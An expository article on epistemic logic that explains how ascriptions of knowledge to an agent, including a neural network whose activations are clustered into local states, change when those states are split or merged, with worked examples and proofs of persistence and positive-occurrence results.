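# How knowledge ascriptions change when an agent's local states are split or merged

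## What does it mean to say that a network knows something?

Epistemic logic studies when it is true that someone knows a fact, and what follows if they do. Philosophers founded it in the 1950s and 1960s. Computer scientists later took it up for a practical reason, described in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990). Engineers who designed protocols for communicating machines already talked about what the machines knew. They would argue, for example, that a sender that has received an acknowledgement knows its packet arrived and can safely delete its own copy. But formal proofs about the same protocols left knowledge out, so the word had no exact meaning.

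The interpreted system is a model that gives "knows" a meaning for networks. In this model, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation where it has the same information as it has now. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, trace the model to Parikh and Ramanujam, to Halpern and Moses, and to Rosenschein, who arrived at it independently. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in the standard textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, use "agent" for robots, message buffers and even wires. A neural network can be an agent too.

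To say what a neural network knows, somebody has to decide what counts as its information, often by sorting its internal activity into groups. The same network, given the same input, can count as knowing different things under different groupings.

### Runs, points and local states

A run is one complete possible history of a system, and a point (r, m) is run r at time m. At each point, every agent has a local state, which is the part of the situation that the modeller counts as available to that agent. Everything else belongs to the environment. The model must also specify which basic facts are true at which points. Halpern and Moses call these ground facts, meaning facts about the system that do not mention anyone's knowledge, such as "register x contains 0".

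Knowledge then takes one clause. In the form that Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025), in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, give it, with K p standing for "the agent knows p":

K p holds at (r, m) if and only if p holds at every point (r′, m′) where the agent has the same local state as at (r, m).

The clause for K p compares all points at which the agent has the same local state, across runs and times. A machine without a clock can be in the same local state at noon and at midnight, in which case it does not know which it is. The current point is always among those compared, so whatever an agent knows is true, which distinguishes knowledge from belief. But p can be true without being known, because K p is false if there is even one point with the same local state where p is false, called a witness.

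Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan, in *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, include in an agent's local state all the information about the system that the agent can access, whether as a plain list of variables or in a more structured form. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, suggests as a rule of thumb that the local state contain the local information the agent may use when deciding what to do. Depending on the application, that could be the agent's whole current memory or a record of every event so far. The mathematics works for any choice of local state.

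The choice has consequences even in tiny systems. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* considers a system with two variables, x and y, in which y starts at 0 and x can start at any value. If the agent's local state contains only y, and x belongs to the environment, then the agent never knows whether x is 0. Put x into the local state and the agent always knows. Nothing in the machinery has changed, only the modeller's line between agent and environment. (The supply of runs matters as well: if x can only start at 0, the agent knows that x is 0 without having access to it.)

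### Knowledge seen from outside

The clause does not require the agent to do anything. Moses calls the definition "completely external" and illustrates it with a bedside lamp. When the switch is off, the lamp is dark in every run, so the switch knows that the lamp is not lit. When the switch is on, it knows that the lamp is shining if the bulb, cord and plug work in every run, but not if the bulb has burnt out in some run. Ascribing this knowledge to the switch does not imply that it has thoughts about the lamp. Halpern and Moses likewise ascribe knowledge to a processor that is not aware of it and performs no computation to obtain it.

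In this sense, a network knows p if, across a stated set of runs, p is true whenever the network is in its present local state. Suppose every genuine receipt in a collection of documents happened to carry a blue stamp, and no forgery did. A network whose local state recorded the stamp's colour would then know which receipts were genuine, even if it never used the colour. An agent also counts as knowing every logical consequence of its information, however hard that is to work out.

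This notion of knowledge is too thin for some purposes. Halpern and Moses think there is no single correct account of what a processor knows, and they mention a stricter one on which it knows only what is written explicitly in a designated part of its storage. One large advantage of the thin notion is that, once someone has fixed the runs, the local states and the ground facts, two people who disagree about machine minds can check whether K p holds and will get the same answer.

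### Fitting a neural network into the model

When a neural network processes a prompt, each of its layers computes lists of numbers. A list taken at a particular layer and position in the text is called an activation vector. We can treat the processing of one prompt as a run, and a moment in that processing as a point.

The local state could be the entire activation vector, though this choice has difficulties discussed later. The alternative is a clustering, which is a rule that assigns each activation vector to a group. The group's label is then the local state, so vectors with the same label count as the same information. A common method, k-means, places a fixed number of centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest centre.

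Researchers have long treated clusters as states, though mostly without discussing knowledge. In the early 1990s, Giles and colleagues clustered the activation vectors of recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time. They used the clusters as the states of a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a limited number of states. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, build on that work to extract machines that rewrite one string as another, for instance to turn a verb and its grammatical tags into the inflected form.

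The same can be done with transformers, the design behind current language models. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial process with four hidden states, sorted their activations into four clusters by k-means, and then swapped activations between sequences. If the clusters capture what the network's output depends on, swapping in an activation from the same cluster should change the output less than swapping in one from a different cluster. The difference between the two changes, in a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, was 0.227 when the visible symbols revealed the hidden state clearly, 0.072 when they revealed it moderately well, and 0.002 when they barely revealed it. All the networks predicted the next symbol almost as well as an ideal predictor, so poor training does not explain the drop.

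The knowledge clause would give an answer in all three settings because the labels are taken as given. Whether the labels are good has to be judged separately.

### Cells, and finer and coarser partitions

The points at which an agent has a given local state form a cell. The agent cannot tell these points apart, but Fagin and colleagues caution that this means only that its information does not determine which of them is the actual one. Every point lies in exactly one cell, and the cells together make up the partition.

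To find where an agent knows p, we can mark the points where p is true and look for the cells that lie wholly inside the marked region. The agent knows p at every point of those cells and nowhere else.

One partition is finer than another if each of its cells lies inside a cell of the other; the other is then coarser. In terms of local states, there is a map f that sends each fine state to exactly one coarse state, so that for every point x

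> coarse state at x = f(fine state at x).

The two descriptions are equivalent. If there is such a map, any two points that share a fine state must share a coarse one, so each fine cell lies inside a single coarse cell. Conversely, if every fine cell lies inside some coarse cell, we can define f by sending each fine state to the state of the coarse cell that contains its cell. Several fine states may map to the same coarse state, but each fine state maps to only one. Under this definition a partition also counts as finer than itself, which causes no problems.

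In Halpern and Moses's framework, a processor's knowledge depends on what they call its view, which must be a function of the processor's history. The finest view is the complete history, and the coarsest is the same for every history. Even a processor with the coarsest view knows every fact that is true at all points of the system.

A refinement replaces a partition with a finer one over the same points, and a coarsening replaces it with a coarser one. Ginn and colleagues do both. When one of their clusters leads to conflicting next steps on the same input symbol, they train a small classifier to split it into two or more. They then minimise the resulting machine, which merges states that behave alike. They do this to build an accurate machine, but anyone using the clusters to determine what the network knows would get different answers before and after these changes.

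Many pairs of partitions stand in neither relation. Each separates some points that the other lumps together, and no map runs in either direction.

### "Does not know that" and "does not know whether"

Ordinary English does not always distinguish two kinds of not knowing. An agent does not know *that* p if its cell contains at least one point where p is false. It does not know *whether* p if its cell contains some points where p is true and some where p is false. Fagin and colleagues describe a walker in sunny San Francisco who has no information about London. The walker considers both sun and rain possible in London, and so does not know whether it is sunny there.

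Knowing that p differs from knowing whether p when p is false. An agent can know only truths, so at a point where p is false it cannot know that p, whatever its partition. It can still know that p is false, and therefore know whether p. For example, a walker with a reliable report of rain in London knows whether it is sunny there, but does not know that it is sunny.

For any fact p, an agent knows p, knows not-p, or knows neither. It knows whether p in the first two cases but not in the third. In what follows, a verdict of knowledge is the finding that the agent knows p, and a verdict of ignorance is the finding that it does not know p. An agent can therefore receive a verdict of ignorance and still know not-p.

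### Eight prompts about invoices

Suppose a neural network assistant receives eight prompts, each with an invoice attached, asking whether the invoice is paid. Let p be "the invoice is paid", which is true for prompts 1 to 4 and false for prompts 5 to 8. The assistant answers "paid" to all eight.

The processing of each prompt is a run. Take one moment in each run, just before the answer begins, so that there are eight points in all and the number of the prompt can stand for its point. Three clusterings of the activation vectors at that moment are on offer:

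- Clustering A has the cells {1,2} and {3,4,5,6,7,8}.
- Clustering B has the cells {1}, {2}, {3,4}, {5,6} and {7,8}.
- Clustering D has the cells {1,5}, {2,3}, {4,6} and {7,8}.

B is finer than A. The map sends B's cells {1} and {2} to A's cell {1,2}, and B's other three cells to A's large cell. D is neither finer nor coarser than A, because it groups prompts 1 and 5, which A separates, and separates prompts 1 and 2, which A groups.

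The clause now settles every entry.

| Prompt | Is p true? | Under A the assistant | Under B the assistant | Under D the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | knows p | knows p | knows neither |
| 2 | yes | knows p | knows p | knows p |
| 3 | yes | knows neither | knows p | knows p |
| 4 | yes | knows neither | knows p | knows neither |
| 5 | no | knows neither | knows not-p | knows neither |
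| 6 | no | knows neither | knows not-p | knows neither |
| 7 | no | knows neither | knows not-p | knows not-p |
| 8 | no | knows neither | knows not-p | knows not-p |

Under A, the cell containing prompt 3 also contains prompts 5 to 8, where the invoice is unpaid, any one of which is enough to make K p false at prompt 3. Under B the cell is {3,4}, and under D it is {2,3}. The invoice is paid at every prompt in both cells, so under B and D the assistant knows that it is paid. At prompt 1, the assistant knows this under A and B but not under D, because D puts prompt 1 in a cell with prompt 5.

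At prompt 5 the invoice is unpaid, so under all three clusterings the assistant does not know that it is paid. But under B the assistant knows that the invoice is unpaid, while under A and D it does not know whether it is paid.

No row has "knows p" in one column and "knows not-p" in another, and no choice of clustering could produce such a row, because p and not-p would both have to be true of the same invoice. Where two columns disagree, one says that the network knows p or knows not-p, and the other says that it knows neither. Going from A to B removes no knowledge entries, which is an instance of the persistence theorem about finer partitions. Going from A to D removes one, at prompt 1, and adds three, at prompts 3, 7 and 8.

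The assistant's behaviour does not help to choose a column, because the assistant gives the same answer to all eight prompts. Moses calls an action conscious when the agent's local state determines whether the agent performs it. This test rules out none of A, B and D, since the answer "paid" passes it under all three and would pass even if all eight prompts were in a single cell.

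## What does a finer partition preserve, and what can it overturn?

In the invoice example, refining clustering A into B preserved all of the assistant's knowledge, but switching from A to D did not. Both outcomes follow from general results about partitions. These results concern ground facts over a fixed set of points, so the prompts stay the same and only the cells change.

### Knowledge survives refinement

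The proof is short if we treat a fact as a set of points, as Samet (2010) does. Write [p] for the set of points where p is true, and C(x) for the cell that contains the point x under a partition C. The agent knows p at x exactly when

> C(x) ⊆ [p],

which means that every point of the cell belongs to [p]. The persistence theorem then runs as follows:

> If the partition F is finer than C, and the agent knows the ground fact p at x under C, then it knows p at x under F.

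Because F is finer than C, F(x) lies inside some cell of C. That cell contains x, so it must be C(x). If the agent knows p at x under C, then C(x) ⊆ [p], so F(x) ⊆ [p] and the agent also knows p at x under F.

The idea is old. The textbook chapter *A Model for Knowledge* states informally that the fewer worlds an agent considers possible, "the more he knows". The proof needs p to be a ground fact because [p] must stay the same when the cells change. The theorem does not cover facts about somebody's knowledge, since these may change truth value when the partition changes.

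The contrapositive of the theorem is that coarsening a partition preserves ignorance. If the agent does not know p at x under F, then p is false at some point in F(x). That point is also in C(x), which contains F(x), so the agent does not know p under C either.

The theorem also applies to not-p. If the agent knows under C that the invoice is unpaid, it also knows this under F. So an agent that knows whether p still knows whether p after any refinement, and with the same answer.

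### Only a finer partition can guarantee this

*Simple Axioms for Local Properties* (Balbiani, van der Hoek and Kuijer, 2023) discusses an agent b who knows everything that agent a knows. The corresponding axiom is "if a knows p, then b knows p", and the corresponding condition on the model is that a considers possible every situation that b considers possible. If we read a and b as the same network under two clusterings, the axiom is the persistence theorem, and the condition is that b's clustering is finer than a's.

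Conversely, if at every point the agent still knows under F every fact it knows under C, then F is finer than C. For any point x, let q be the fact "the current point lies in C(x)". The agent knows q at x under C, since [q] is C(x). By assumption it also knows q at x under F, so F(x) ⊆ C(x). This holds at every x, so F is finer than C.

When two partitions cross, each therefore gives the agent some knowledge that the other does not. At prompt 1, the assistant knows under A that the prompt is 1 or 2, and under D that it is 1 or 5, but it loses either piece of knowledge if it switches to the other partition. Neither partition gives the assistant more knowledge in any general sense, though someone who cares only about whether the invoice is paid may still find one of them better.

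*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) sorted language models' states in two ways, by what the model reported and by how it went on to behave, and the two partitions crossed in the smaller models. A clustering with more clusters is not necessarily finer. D has four cells and A has two, yet D is not finer than A. If we run k-means again with more centres, all the centres can move, and the new groups may cut across the old ones. Splitting existing groups without moving points between them guarantees a refinement.

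The theorem can still apply at a particular point x when two partitions cross, because the proof uses only the cells that contain x. Balbiani and colleagues study local versions of the usual conditions, which hold in some situations and not in others. At prompt 7, D's cell {7,8} lies inside A's cell {3,4,5,6,7,8}, so whatever the assistant knows there under A, it also knows under D. The same is true at prompts 4, 6 and 8, but not at prompts 1, 2, 3 and 5.

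### Ignorance survives only if a witness remains

Suppose the agent does not know p at x under C, and we replace C with the finer partition F. By the knowledge clause, the agent still does not know p at x exactly when F(x) contains a point where p is false. To check this, we can list the points in C(x) where p is false and see whether any of them is also in F(x).

At prompt 3, the move from A to B removes all four witnesses, prompts 5 to 8, and so overturns the verdict of ignorance. If we had instead split A's large cell into {3,4,5} and {6,7,8}, prompt 5 would have remained as a witness and the verdict would have stood. Of the 203 ways to divide those six prompts into cells, including leaving them together, only 67 result in the assistant knowing at prompt 3 that the invoice is paid. These are the divisions in which prompt 3 is alone or with prompt 4 only. The counts are not probabilities,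 since clustering does not produce divisions at random.

Prompt 5 is different because its invoice is unpaid. Prompt 5 stays in its cell under any refinement, so the assistant cannot come to know there that the invoice is paid. A refinement can, however, overturn the verdict that the assistant does not know *whether* the invoice is paid. That verdict holds only if the smaller cell contains both a paid invoice and an unpaid one. B's cell {5,6} contains only unpaid ones, so under B the assistant knows that the invoice is unpaid.

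The four cases are:

| Verdict at a point | After refinement | After coarsening |
|---|---|---|
| knows p | always survives | survives if p is true throughout the larger cell |
| does not know p | survives if a witness remains | always survives |
| knows whether p | always survives | survives if p has one truth value throughout the larger cell |
| does not know whether p | survives if the smaller cell still has points of both kinds | always survives |

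In the entries with an "if", the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

A single point where p is false is enough to keep the agent from knowing p anywhere in a cell. If p is true at a million points in the cell and false at one, a refinement that separates off that one point lets the agent know p at all the others. But if a refinement separates off almost all the points where p is false and leaves even one in the cell, the agent still does not know p there.

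When p is true at x, some partition of the points overturns the agent's ignorance of p at x, for example one that puts x in a cell by itself. A clustering may be unable to do this, because it depends only on the activation vectors and must put points with identical vectors in the same cell.

### How fine is fine enough?

Each fact p has a threshold partition, {p, not-p}, with at most two cells, which separates the points where p is true from those where it is false. The agent knows whether p at every point if and only if its own partition is at least as fine as {p, not-p}.

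The agent knows whether p at x only if C(x) lies wholly inside [p] or wholly outside it. If this holds at every point, then every cell of C lies inside a cell of {p, not-p}, so C is by definition finer than {p, not-p}. If some cell of C contains both points where p is true and points where p is false, the agent does not know whether p at any point of that cell.

In the invoice example, the threshold partition is {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8}. B is finer than this, so under B the assistant always knows whether the invoice is paid. A and D are not finer, because A's large cell and D's cells {1,5} and {4,6} each contain prompts from both sides. A clustering with only the two threshold cells would do better on this question than D, which has four cells. A partition that is not finer than the threshold partition can still allow some knowledge of p. Under A, for example, the assistant knows at prompts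 1 and 2 that the invoice is paid.

Logicians call facts that meet this condition local. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Su (2002), in *Modal Logics with a Linear Hierarchy of Local Propositional Quantifiers*, call a proposition local to an agent if it is a union of the agent's cells, and point out that the agent can always determine whether such a proposition is true. *Knowledge and simplicial complexes* (2020) equivalently defines a variable as local to an agent if it has the same value at any two points that the agent cannot tell apart.

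A partition with k cells has 2ᵏ unions of cells, counting the empty one, so the agent can always determine the truth of 2ᵏ facts. If we count every set of prompts as a fact, the eight prompts allow 256 facts. The assistant can always determine 4 of them under A, 16 under D and 32 under B. Two of the 4 under A are trivial, since one is always true and the other is never true. Refining a partition can only add to the facts the agent can determine, because any union of old cells is also a union of new ones. Engelhardt and colleagues use this property in their study of agents whose partitions form a chain from finest to coarsest. Their practical example is a computer system with ranked secrecy levels, in which every fact local to one level is also local to the levels above it.

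An agent that always knows the answers to several questions must have a partition that separates any two points where any of those answers differ. Two independent yes-or-no questions require at least four cells, and twenty require at least 2²⁰, or just over a million. A clustering with a few dozen groups can therefore settle only a few independent yes-or-no questions at every point, no matter which groups it uses.

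### The finest view and the coarsest

Halpern and Moses get both the finest and the coarsest partition by varying the processor's view, which can be any function of its history. The history is the processor's initial state and the messages it has sent and received so far, in order, plus its clock readings if it has a clock. The view might be the contents of the processor's memory, for example, or just its position in its program.

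Since the history determines every view, Halpern and Moses conclude that the complete-history view gives processors "at least as much knowledge about the ground formulas" as any other. They do not give a proof, but their conclusion is the persistence theorem applied to the finest partition their framework allows, with the same restriction to ground facts.

They use the complete history mainly to prove that processors cannot perform certain actions. If processors cannot perform an action even when they can use everything in their histories, they cannot perform it at all. A proof that an action needs very little information, on the other hand, may suggest an efficient protocol for it.

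A related result concerns how processors can reach a joint decision when some of them are faulty. According to *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025), if processors exchange all the information they have, the working ones can decide no later than they would under any other scheme. The full exchange may be impractical or require intractable computations, so the paper then examines which protocols are best under limited exchanges. This comparison is looser than the one in the persistence theorem because it matches runs of different protocols instead of redrawing cells over one set of points.

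The coarsest partition has a single cell containing every point, so under it the processor knows only the facts that are true everywhere in the system. The processor keeps this knowledge under every other view, because every other partition is finer.

All eight prompts in the clustered-network example come with an invoice attached. Under A, B, D and any other clustering, the assistant therefore "knows" that there is an invoice. It would know this even if its activations were the same for all eight prompts. The verdict is robust, but it depends only on the choice of prompts and gives us no information about the network.

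Facts of this kind are the only ones that an agent knows under every partition, since the single-cell partition is one of them. In a narrower family that excludes that partition, a robust verdict can be informative. At prompt 2, for instance, the assistant knows under A, B and D that the invoice is paid, although half the invoices in the set are unpaid. A sensible first check on any verdict of knowledge is therefore whether p is false anywhere in the chosen runs, because if it isn't, the agent knows p however its states are clustered.

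### Adding a clock and a memory

A natural chain of finer partitions comes from giving an agent more memory. Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, begin with a machine that moves from state to state and an agent that makes an observation at each state. From the same paths through the machine they build three versions of the agent's local state at time m:

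- the current observation only;
- the current observation together with the time m;
- the whole sequence of observations from time 0 to time m, which they call synchronous perfect recall.

Each version determines the one before it. From the full sequence we can read off the last observation and, by counting, the time. Dropping the time then leaves just the observation. So perfect recall gives the finest partition of the three, and the current observation alone gives the coarsest.

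For example, a machine could have two runs, displaying the symbols a, b, b in one and b, b, b in the other. An agent sees one symbol at a time, and we ask what the agent knows at the second step of the run abb.

| Local state | Points in the cell | Knows the current symbol is b | Knows there have been at least two symbols | Knows the first symbol was a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| current observation | 5 | yes | no | no |
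| observation and clock | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| full history | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

With only the current observation, the agent cannot tell this point from any other at which the display shows b. One of those points is the first step of bbb, so the agent does not know that there have been at least two symbols. Adding the clock rules out that point, and the agent then knows this. The second step of bbb is still in the cell, however, so the agent does not know that the first symbol was a. Only the full history rules out that second point and gives the agent this knowledge.

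An analyst can use the persistence theorem to choose which version suits which purpose. If an agent knows something from its current observation alone, it will also know it with any amount of memory. To show that an agent doesn't know something however much it remembers, the analyst can assume perfect recall. For example, if an eavesdropper who remembers everything does not know a secret, neither does one with the same observations and a worse memory. This helps to explain why security analysts work with the full history. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) defines perfect recall in much the same way, as the history of all the variables the agent can observe, and recommends it where security or the best use of information is at stake.

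Some kinds of memory do not fit into the chain. Suppose an agent without a clock remembers the sequence of symbols but does not notice repetitions. It cannot tell the second step of abb from the third, since it remembers "ab" at both, but it can tell the second step of abb from the second step of bbb. An agent with only a clock and the current symbol can make the first distinction but not the second, so neither agent's partition refines the other's.

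*Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* defines perfect recall to mean that if an agent cannot tell two points apart, it went through the same sequence of local states on the way to both. Perfect recall also generally requires an unbounded number of local states, because there is no limit to the number of different histories an agent may have. A clustering with a fixed number of groups therefore cannot give a network perfect recall over inputs of unbounded length.

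The persistence theorem compares two partitions at one point and does not cover how knowledge changes over time. Halpern and Moses give the example of a processor that knows it is 3 o'clock by its own clock. An hour later it no longer knows this, because it is no longer true, but if its view is its complete history, it still knows that it once knew it. If its view is only its current state, the processor can also forget things that are still true, since different histories may lead to the same state.

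An agent with full memory keeps what it learns about facts that are fixed at the start. *Assuming You Knew* (2026) studies what an observer can work out about a program's inputs from the events it can see. An invisible event leaves the set of possible inputs unchanged, and a visible one either leaves it unchanged or shrinks it, so the observer never has to reconsider an input it has ruled out.

The same definition of knowledge determines what a monitor can justifiably report. A monitor is a program that watches another system to check whether it has some property. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) count a property as established after a series of observations if it holds in every run that could have produced them. They prove that this is the same as knowledge under perfect recall. A monitor that discards part of its record has a coarser partition, so it can lose verdicts but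 cannot gain any.

### Extra detail as a leak

In computer security, new knowledge is often exactly what the designer wants to prevent. Engineers commonly start from an abstract model of a system, prove that it keeps its secrets, and then move step by step towards a detailed model of the real machine. They call this process refinement too, but their refinement replaces one model with another, which is a larger change than redrawing the cells of a partition. Baumann, Dam and colleagues (2021), in *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement*, study what an observer may learn along the way. Their models are similar to interpreted systems, and they treat added state variables as a possible source of new observational power. Baumann and colleagues give cache state and time as examples. (A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data close to the processor.)

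Suppose a program looks up one of two table entries, depending on a secret bit, and prints "done" in either case. In a model that records only the output, the observer's cell contains runs with both values of the bit, so the observer does not know it. On a real processor, a lookup is faster when the entry is cached. If only the entry for 0 is cached, including the lookup time in the observer's local state splits the cell in two. The observer now knows the bit, because the runs with the other value are in the other cell.

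Baumann and colleagues require that a refinement step give the observer no knowledge beyond what is already available in the abstract model. This still allows some splits. If lookup times vary at random over the same range for both values of the bit, measuring the time divides the runs into many small cells, but each cell still contains runs with 0 and runs with 1, so the observer learns nothing about the bit. For facts that the abstract model can express, a split is harmless if every new cell still contains a detailed version of each abstract run that the observer could not previously rule out. This is the witness condition applied to all such facts at once.

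The idea has predecessors. In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan had already proposed a form of refinement in which moving from specification to implementation never gives an adversary more access to hidden information. In *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement* (2019), the abstract model sets an upper limit on what an observer of the detailed model may know. The paper lists caches, processor pipelines and speculative execution as features that can break this limit. The limit can allow some disclosure. For example, a password checker has to reveal whether a guess was right, and since the abstract model already reveals this, the detailed model may too.

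This setting involves more than a simple change of partition. A detailed model may contain new secrets, unrelated to any in the abstract model, and a rule that limits the observer to the abstract model's knowledge does not automatically protect them. The rule can also fail when one piece of a program runs after another, even if each piece obeys it separately. The first piece might leave a trace of the secret in the cache where the observer cannot see it, and the second might then run faster or slower because of that trace. Baumann and colleagues deal with this by attaching conditions to the start and end of each piece, so that the second piece can rely only on what the first guarantees. Their refinements may also remove some of the abstract model's possible behaviours. This changes the set of runs, so the persistence theorem no longer applies as it stands. *A Case Study in Information Flow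 Refinement for Low Level Systems* (Guanciale, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) later applied the approach to a separation kernel, the layer of software that keeps programs on a shared machine isolated from one another.

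## What happens to knowledge about knowledge?

The persistence theorem covers only ground facts. Whether a statement such as "the assistant does not know that the invoice is paid" is true at a given point depends on the assistant's partition. Refining that partition can shrink the set of points where the statement is true. Another agent whose cell lay inside the old set may have a cell that is not contained in the new one. That agent then no longer knows that the assistant does not know the invoice is paid, even though their own partition has not changed.

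### Adding a user to the invoice example

Suppose the invoice example also has a user who cannot tell any of the eight prompts apart, even by reading the assistant's answer, which is always "paid". The user's partition therefore has a single cell containing all eight prompts.

The claim "the user knows that the assistant does not know the invoice is unpaid" is true under clustering A and false under clustering B, although only the assistant's clusters differ. Under A, every unpaid invoice is in the cell {3,4,5,6,7,8} together with two paid ones, so the assistant never knows that an invoice is unpaid. The user knows this because it is true at all eight prompts. Under B, the assistant knows at prompts 5 to 8 that the invoice is unpaid, and the user cannot rule those prompts out.

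The user can gain knowledge in the same way. Under B, the assistant knows at every prompt whether the invoice is paid, so the user knows that the assistant knows this. Under A, the user doesn't know that, because at prompts 3 to 8 the assistant doesn't know whether the invoice is paid.

Claims such as "the assistant knows that the user does not know whether the invoice is paid" matter when we judge whether an assistant deceived someone. The user doesn't know whether the invoice is paid at any prompt, so the assistant knows about the user's ignorance under A, B and every other clustering. Only a change to the user's partition can make the claim false. If we add to the user's local state a bank statement that shows whether the invoice is paid, the user's partition becomes {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8}, and the claim is false at every prompt.

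| Claim | Assistant under A | Assistant under B | Assistant under A, user has the bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user knows that the assistant does not know the invoice is unpaid | true | false | true |
| The assistant knows that the user does not know whether the invoice is paid | true | true | false |
| The user knows that the assistant knows whether the invoice is paid | false | true | false |
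| The user considers it possible that the assistant knows the invoice is paid | true | true | true at prompts 1 to 4 only |

### Which nested claims survive?

We can predict most of this table from the position of the negations. Kᵢ stands for "agent i knows that". An occurrence of Kᵢ is positive if it is under an even number of negations, including zero, and negative if it is under an odd number. In the first claim in the table, the user's operator is positive and the assistant's is negative. (The negation in "unpaid" is inside the assistant's operator, so it does not count.) In the last claim, "considers it possible that" means "does not know that it is false that", so the assistant's operator is under two negations and is positive, while the user's is under one and is negative.

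The positive-occurrence rule is:

Suppose we refine some agents' partitions and leave the others fixed. A claim that is true at a point remains true there if the refined agents' knowledge operators occur in it only positively. The other agents' operators may occur anywhere.

To prove it, we first push every negation inwards until it stands directly in front of a ground fact, replacing "i does not know that φ" with "i considers it possible that not-φ". If the claim meets the rule's condition, we end up with something built only from ground facts, their negations, "and", "or", "i knows that" for any agent i, and "j considers it possible that" for agents j whose partitions are fixed. The proof is then by induction, from the smallest parts of the claim to the largest:

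- Ground facts and their negations do not depend on the cells, so they keep their truth values.
- If the parts of an "and" or an "or" remain true wherever they were true, so does the whole.
- Suppose i knew φ at x. Then φ was true throughout i's old cell, and by the induction hypothesis it is still true at all those points. The new cell lies inside the old one, so i still knows φ.
- Suppose j considered φ possible at x. Then φ was true at some point y in j's cell. It is still true at y, and y is still in the cell because j's partition has not changed.

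The last step fails for an agent whose partition we refine, since the refinement may have moved y into a different cell.

The persistence theorem is the simplest case of the rule, with one operator in front of a ground fact. The mirror image of the rule is that coarsening preserves a true claim if the coarsened agents' operators occur in it only negatively.

The rule gives a sufficient condition, so a claim that fails it may still hold after a particular refinement. For example, if we split A's large cell into {3,5,6} and {4,7,8}, each new cell contains a paid invoice. The assistant therefore still never knows that an invoice is unpaid, and the user still knows that the assistant never knows this. If the rule doesn't cover a claim, we have to check the claim again for each new partition.

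In *Positive Announcements*, van Ditmarsch, French and Hales (2018) study the formulas in which every agent's operators are positive. They describe knowledge of basic facts as stable and its absence as fragile. An observer can verify that someone knows a message's content by seeing them receive it, but must assume that there are no private channels to verify that someone does not know it. Similarly, an analyst who concludes from clustering A that the assistant is ignorant must assume that A has not merged any states that should be separate.

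### Knowing that one does not know

The claim "i knows that it does not know p" is true exactly when i does not know p. This is because all the points in i's cell have the same cell, so i knows p either at all of them or at none. Refinement can therefore make the claim false. At prompt 3, the assistant under A knows that it does not know that the invoice is paid. Under B it knows that the invoice is paid, so it no longer has that self-knowledge. By contrast, "i knows that it knows p" is equivalent to "i knows p" and, if true, remains true under any refinement.

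An agent's knowledge of its own ignorance follows automatically from the partition of its local states. In everyday life, someone who knows that they don't know something has usually noticed a gap in their knowledge, but the external definition of knowledge doesn't require the agent to notice anything. Finding that a network "knows its own ignorance" under some clustering therefore adds nothing to the finding that it is ignorant.

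A related case is the Moore sentence, "p, and i does not know p". Under A, it is true at prompts 3 and 4, where the invoice is paid and the assistant does not know it. The assistant cannot know the Moore sentence under any partition, because knowing the first half would make the second half false. Another agent can, such as a user who is able to narrow the prompt down to 3 or 4 under A. That user would no longer know it under B, where it is false everywhere. As van Ditmarsch, French and Hales point out, a Moore sentence also becomes false as soon as someone truthfully announces it.

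### What a group knows

Distributed knowledge is one of two common ways to ascribe knowledge to a group. A group has distributed knowledge of p if its members could establish p by pooling their information. Formally, p must be true at every point in the intersection of the members' current cells. Such intersections are the cells of the common refinement, the coarsest partition that is at least as fine as each member's.

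Common knowledge is much more demanding, because everyone in the group must know p, know that everyone knows p, and so on without end. The group has common knowledge of p if p is true at every point we can reach from the current one by repeatedly choosing a member and moving to any point in that member's cell. Points that can be reached from one another form the cells of the common coarsening, the finest partition that is coarser than each member's.

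If we refine one member's partition, the cells of the common refinement and of the common coarsening can shrink but not grow. The proof above therefore works for both kinds of group knowledge, provided that we count a group's operator as belonging to every member. This means that the group's operator must occur positively if we refine any member's partition.

In the invoice example, the assistant and the user together have distributed knowledge of exactly what the assistant knows, since the user's single cell adds no information. Their common coarsening is a single cell however the assistant's states are clustered, so they have common knowledge only of facts that are true at all eight prompts, such as that there is an invoice. Refining the assistant's partition therefore cannot give them common knowledge of any new ground fact, but it can change their common knowledge about the assistant.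 Under A, it is common knowledge that the assistant does not know the invoice is unpaid. Under B, it is common knowledge that the assistant knows whether the invoice is paid.

### Refinement and simulation in modal logic

Modal logicians use "refinement" for a more general relation between two models, which need not have the same points. Bozzelli, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2012), in *Refinement Modal Logic*, define it by pairing points of an old model with points of a new one. Three conditions on a pair x and x′ are relevant:

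- **Atoms:** the same ground facts are true at x and x′.
- **Forth:** every point that an agent considers possible at x is paired with one that the agent considers possible at x′.
- **Back:** every point that an agent considers possible at x′ is paired with one that the agent considered possible at x.

A pairing that meets all three conditions for every agent is a bisimulation, and paired points then satisfy the same claims about what individual agents know. A refinement must meet only "atoms" and "back", so agents may lose possibilities but cannot gain new ones. A simulation must meet only "atoms" and "forth", and represents a loss of information. Bozzelli and colleagues also define refinement for a chosen group of agents, where "forth" must still hold for everyone outside the group.

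A finer partition is the special case in which we pair every point with itself. "Atoms" then holds trivially. "Back" holds for an agent whose partition is refined because every point in its new cell was already in its old one, and "forth" holds for the other agents because their cells have not changed. Conversely, if this pairing satisfies "back" for an agent, each of its new cells lies inside an old one, so its new partition is finer.

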